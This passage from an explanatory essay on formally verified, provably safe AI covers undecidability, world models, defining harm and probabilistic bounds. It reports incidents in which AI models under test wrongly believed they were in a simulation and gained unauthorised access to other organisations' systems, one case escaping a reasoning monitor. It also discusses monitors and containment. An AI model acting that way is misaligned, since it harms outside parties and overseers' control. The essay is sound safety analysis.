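2. Someone could then write an AI that runs the verifier on the AI's own code.
3. If the verifier approves the code, the AI produces an output that the judge rejects. If the verifier rejects the code, the AI produces only outputs that the judge accepts.

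The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist. Nayebi's undecidability result for corrigibility has a similar basis.

The theorem rules out a verifier that works for every program, but designers can limit themselves to programs that can be verified. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a few parts that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way is proven to have the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. Policy provers for software agents avoid the problem similarly, by accepting only rules that a solver can always decide.

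Their main example is the property of always finishing. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers always produces an answer. If the input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each output to the judge. But an agent that runs the network in a loop might never finish. An earlier version of the argument, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), therefore requires a counter or similar device that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

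This answers the claim that Rice's theorem makes provably safe AI impossible, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system guaranteed to halt may still be misaligned, even though its alignment is decidable. They also assume that someone has written the judge, and they call writing it the main difficulty in practice.

Deciding the question can also take far too long. A prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, which is more than 10²⁴⁰. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as a tractable limit, but a computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to check that many. If the input can have any length, even a program that always finishes may be impossible to check, because there is always a longer input to try.

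They also do not show that a supervisor's limits would still hold when designers combine parts, the way halting does. The report-writing agent could safely be allowed to read the contacts file or to post to a public page, but not both, because it could then publish the contacts. A judge that looks at one output at a time would miss this kind of leak. For a machine like the drone, a counter that runs out in mid-air is dangerous unless the final state is also a safe resting state.

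Undecidability also covers less than people sometimes claim. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. For example, the theorem does not cover whether a program always stops within 1,000 steps. That property is decidable because the program can read at most 1,000 symbols of its input in that time, which leaves a finite (though enormous) number of cases. Adding a deadline to a stop order therefore makes it easier, in theory, to verify, and also makes it more useful.

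### Modelling people, defining harm and trusting hardware

A more practical objection is that people and societies are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include uncertainty. It can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the specification must then hold in every case.

This works well for a drone near a walkway, since a pedestrian may turn in any direction but can only move so fast. It works much less well for an assistant that answers medical questions, because a reader might respond to sound advice by taking twice the dose. If the model allows every possible reader response, the verifier will reject almost everything useful the assistant could say, just as unlimited gusts removed every safe state in the drone's corridor. For the verifier to approve useful answers, the designers have to exclude some reader responses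 or treat them as improbable, which means predicting human behaviour after all.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody can audit it. Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Other people can then test and dispute them, though the beliefs may still be wrong.

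Harm is equally hard to define. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a formula for harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. A designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgements in ordinary cases but diverge from them once an AI optimises for it.

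Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal goal, which is true but only shows that the difficulty is widespread. More helpfully, they suggest that designers use rules that are stricter than necessary, or have an AI generate cases in which two candidate specifications conflict, so that people can choose between them. Many useful limits also don't refer to harm. Hardware that works only within a set area, expires after a set time or can be switched off remotely has a fairly simple specification. Such limits suit a supervisor well, but they don't constrain what the AI does within them.

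The last objection is that a proof about software doesn't guarantee how the physical world will behave. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible. He argues that a revision of physics might make the proof irrelevant, and that a provably safe design would probably need an infeasible amount of computing power.

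The worry about physics seems the weaker of the two. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where computers operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs down to the chips and sensors, and have devices erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering. The amount of computation required remains a serious obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics don't include.

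### How a doubtful assumption limits a bound

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster if its world model is correct, and the evidence justifies 98% confidence in the model. If the model is wrong, the proof sets no limit on the chance of disaster, which could be as high as 1. So the most anyone can conclude is

P(disaster) ≤ 0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.02.

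The guarantee therefore permits a 2% chance of disaster, about 20,000 times the proved figure. The real chance may be far lower, since a wrong model needn't lead to disaster, but the proof doesn't show that. Lowering the proved figure to one in a billion would leave the total at 2%. Raising confidence in the model to 99.9% would cut the total to about 0.1%, so the effort would be better spent on testing the model.

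The doubt also grows over time. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system with a proof will meet its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 and one step per second, the bound is 94% for ten minutes and 70% for an hour. They suggest deploying an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again. But six ten-minute periods carry the same total risk as an hour, unless the checks in between can detect that the model has gone wrong, so they also recommend a monitor that looks for signs of this and a trustworthy backup system.

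In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that show how an ordinary assumption can fail. During security tests, its AI models received instructions saying they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A proof that the models could not affect outside systems, based on the assumption that the test environment was isolated, would have been valid but would not have prevented the unauthorised access.

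The false assumption was also hard to notice afterwards. Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 test records missed a group of records that included the fourth incident. The models had evidence that their surroundings were real, but tended to discount or misread it. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious case because it treated the model's statements that the environment was a simulation as true. A designer should therefore test such an assumption from outside the AI, for example by trying to reach the internet from the test environment and cancelling the test if it connects.

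These incidents also weaken the argument that an AI must have an accurate world model to be dangerous. One model wrongly concluded that it was working on a replica of the internet and broke into real accounts. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also wants its models to behave well when isolation fails, which a proof of isolation cannot guarantee.

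### What AI-written proofs change

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a joint statement from July 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave, although further research may make such assurances practical. The steering committee included supporters of guaranteed safe AI, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who all helped to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The statement also describes narrower uses of formal verification, such as proving specific properties of AI-written code, of the software around a model or of the measures that contain it.

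The effort needed to prove programs correct is changing quickly. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into finding an algorithm, writing the specification, generating code and proving that the code meets the specification. They considered the last two steps hard. A proof is hard to find but easy to check. One proof checker for the language MetaMath has only 300 lines, so people can trust a proof without trusting the AI that found it.

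Splitting a proof into parts makes it much easier to find. A proof that is a string of 40 binary symbols has about a trillion candidates. If it divides into two independent halves of 20 symbols, there are only about two million in total. AI can help find useful divisions, much as programmers divide a large program into functions.

By May 2026 Ammann was planning for large numbers of AI agents that would produce proofs at a scale no human team could match. For a neural network that controls a physical system, the agents might search for a certificate, which is a function whose existence implies that the system is safe. The drone's barrier function h, the distance left after stopping, is a simple case. Finding a suitable function for a complicated machine may take a lot of computing, but checking it takes far less. Supervisors could benefit because designers could get a new proof each time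 someone changed a limit.

However, making proofs easier to produce doesn't make their premises more reliable. Ammann notes that as the number of proofs grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. An AI can prove that the drone stays out of the loading bay if the wind stays below 12 metres per second, but only measurements can show how strong the wind gets. If the same AI also writes the specification, it may produce one that is easy to satisfy, like the sorting specification that accepted an empty list. Someone also has to confirm that the proof applies to the version of the system that is running.

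Someone has to read the specification and assumptions behind every proof, so people could easily become the bottleneck, as the site manager did with the agents' requests. Ammann's programme is funding tools that would point reviewers to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools will need testing on real reviewers, because people in the capture-the-flag experiments often approved faulty specifications.
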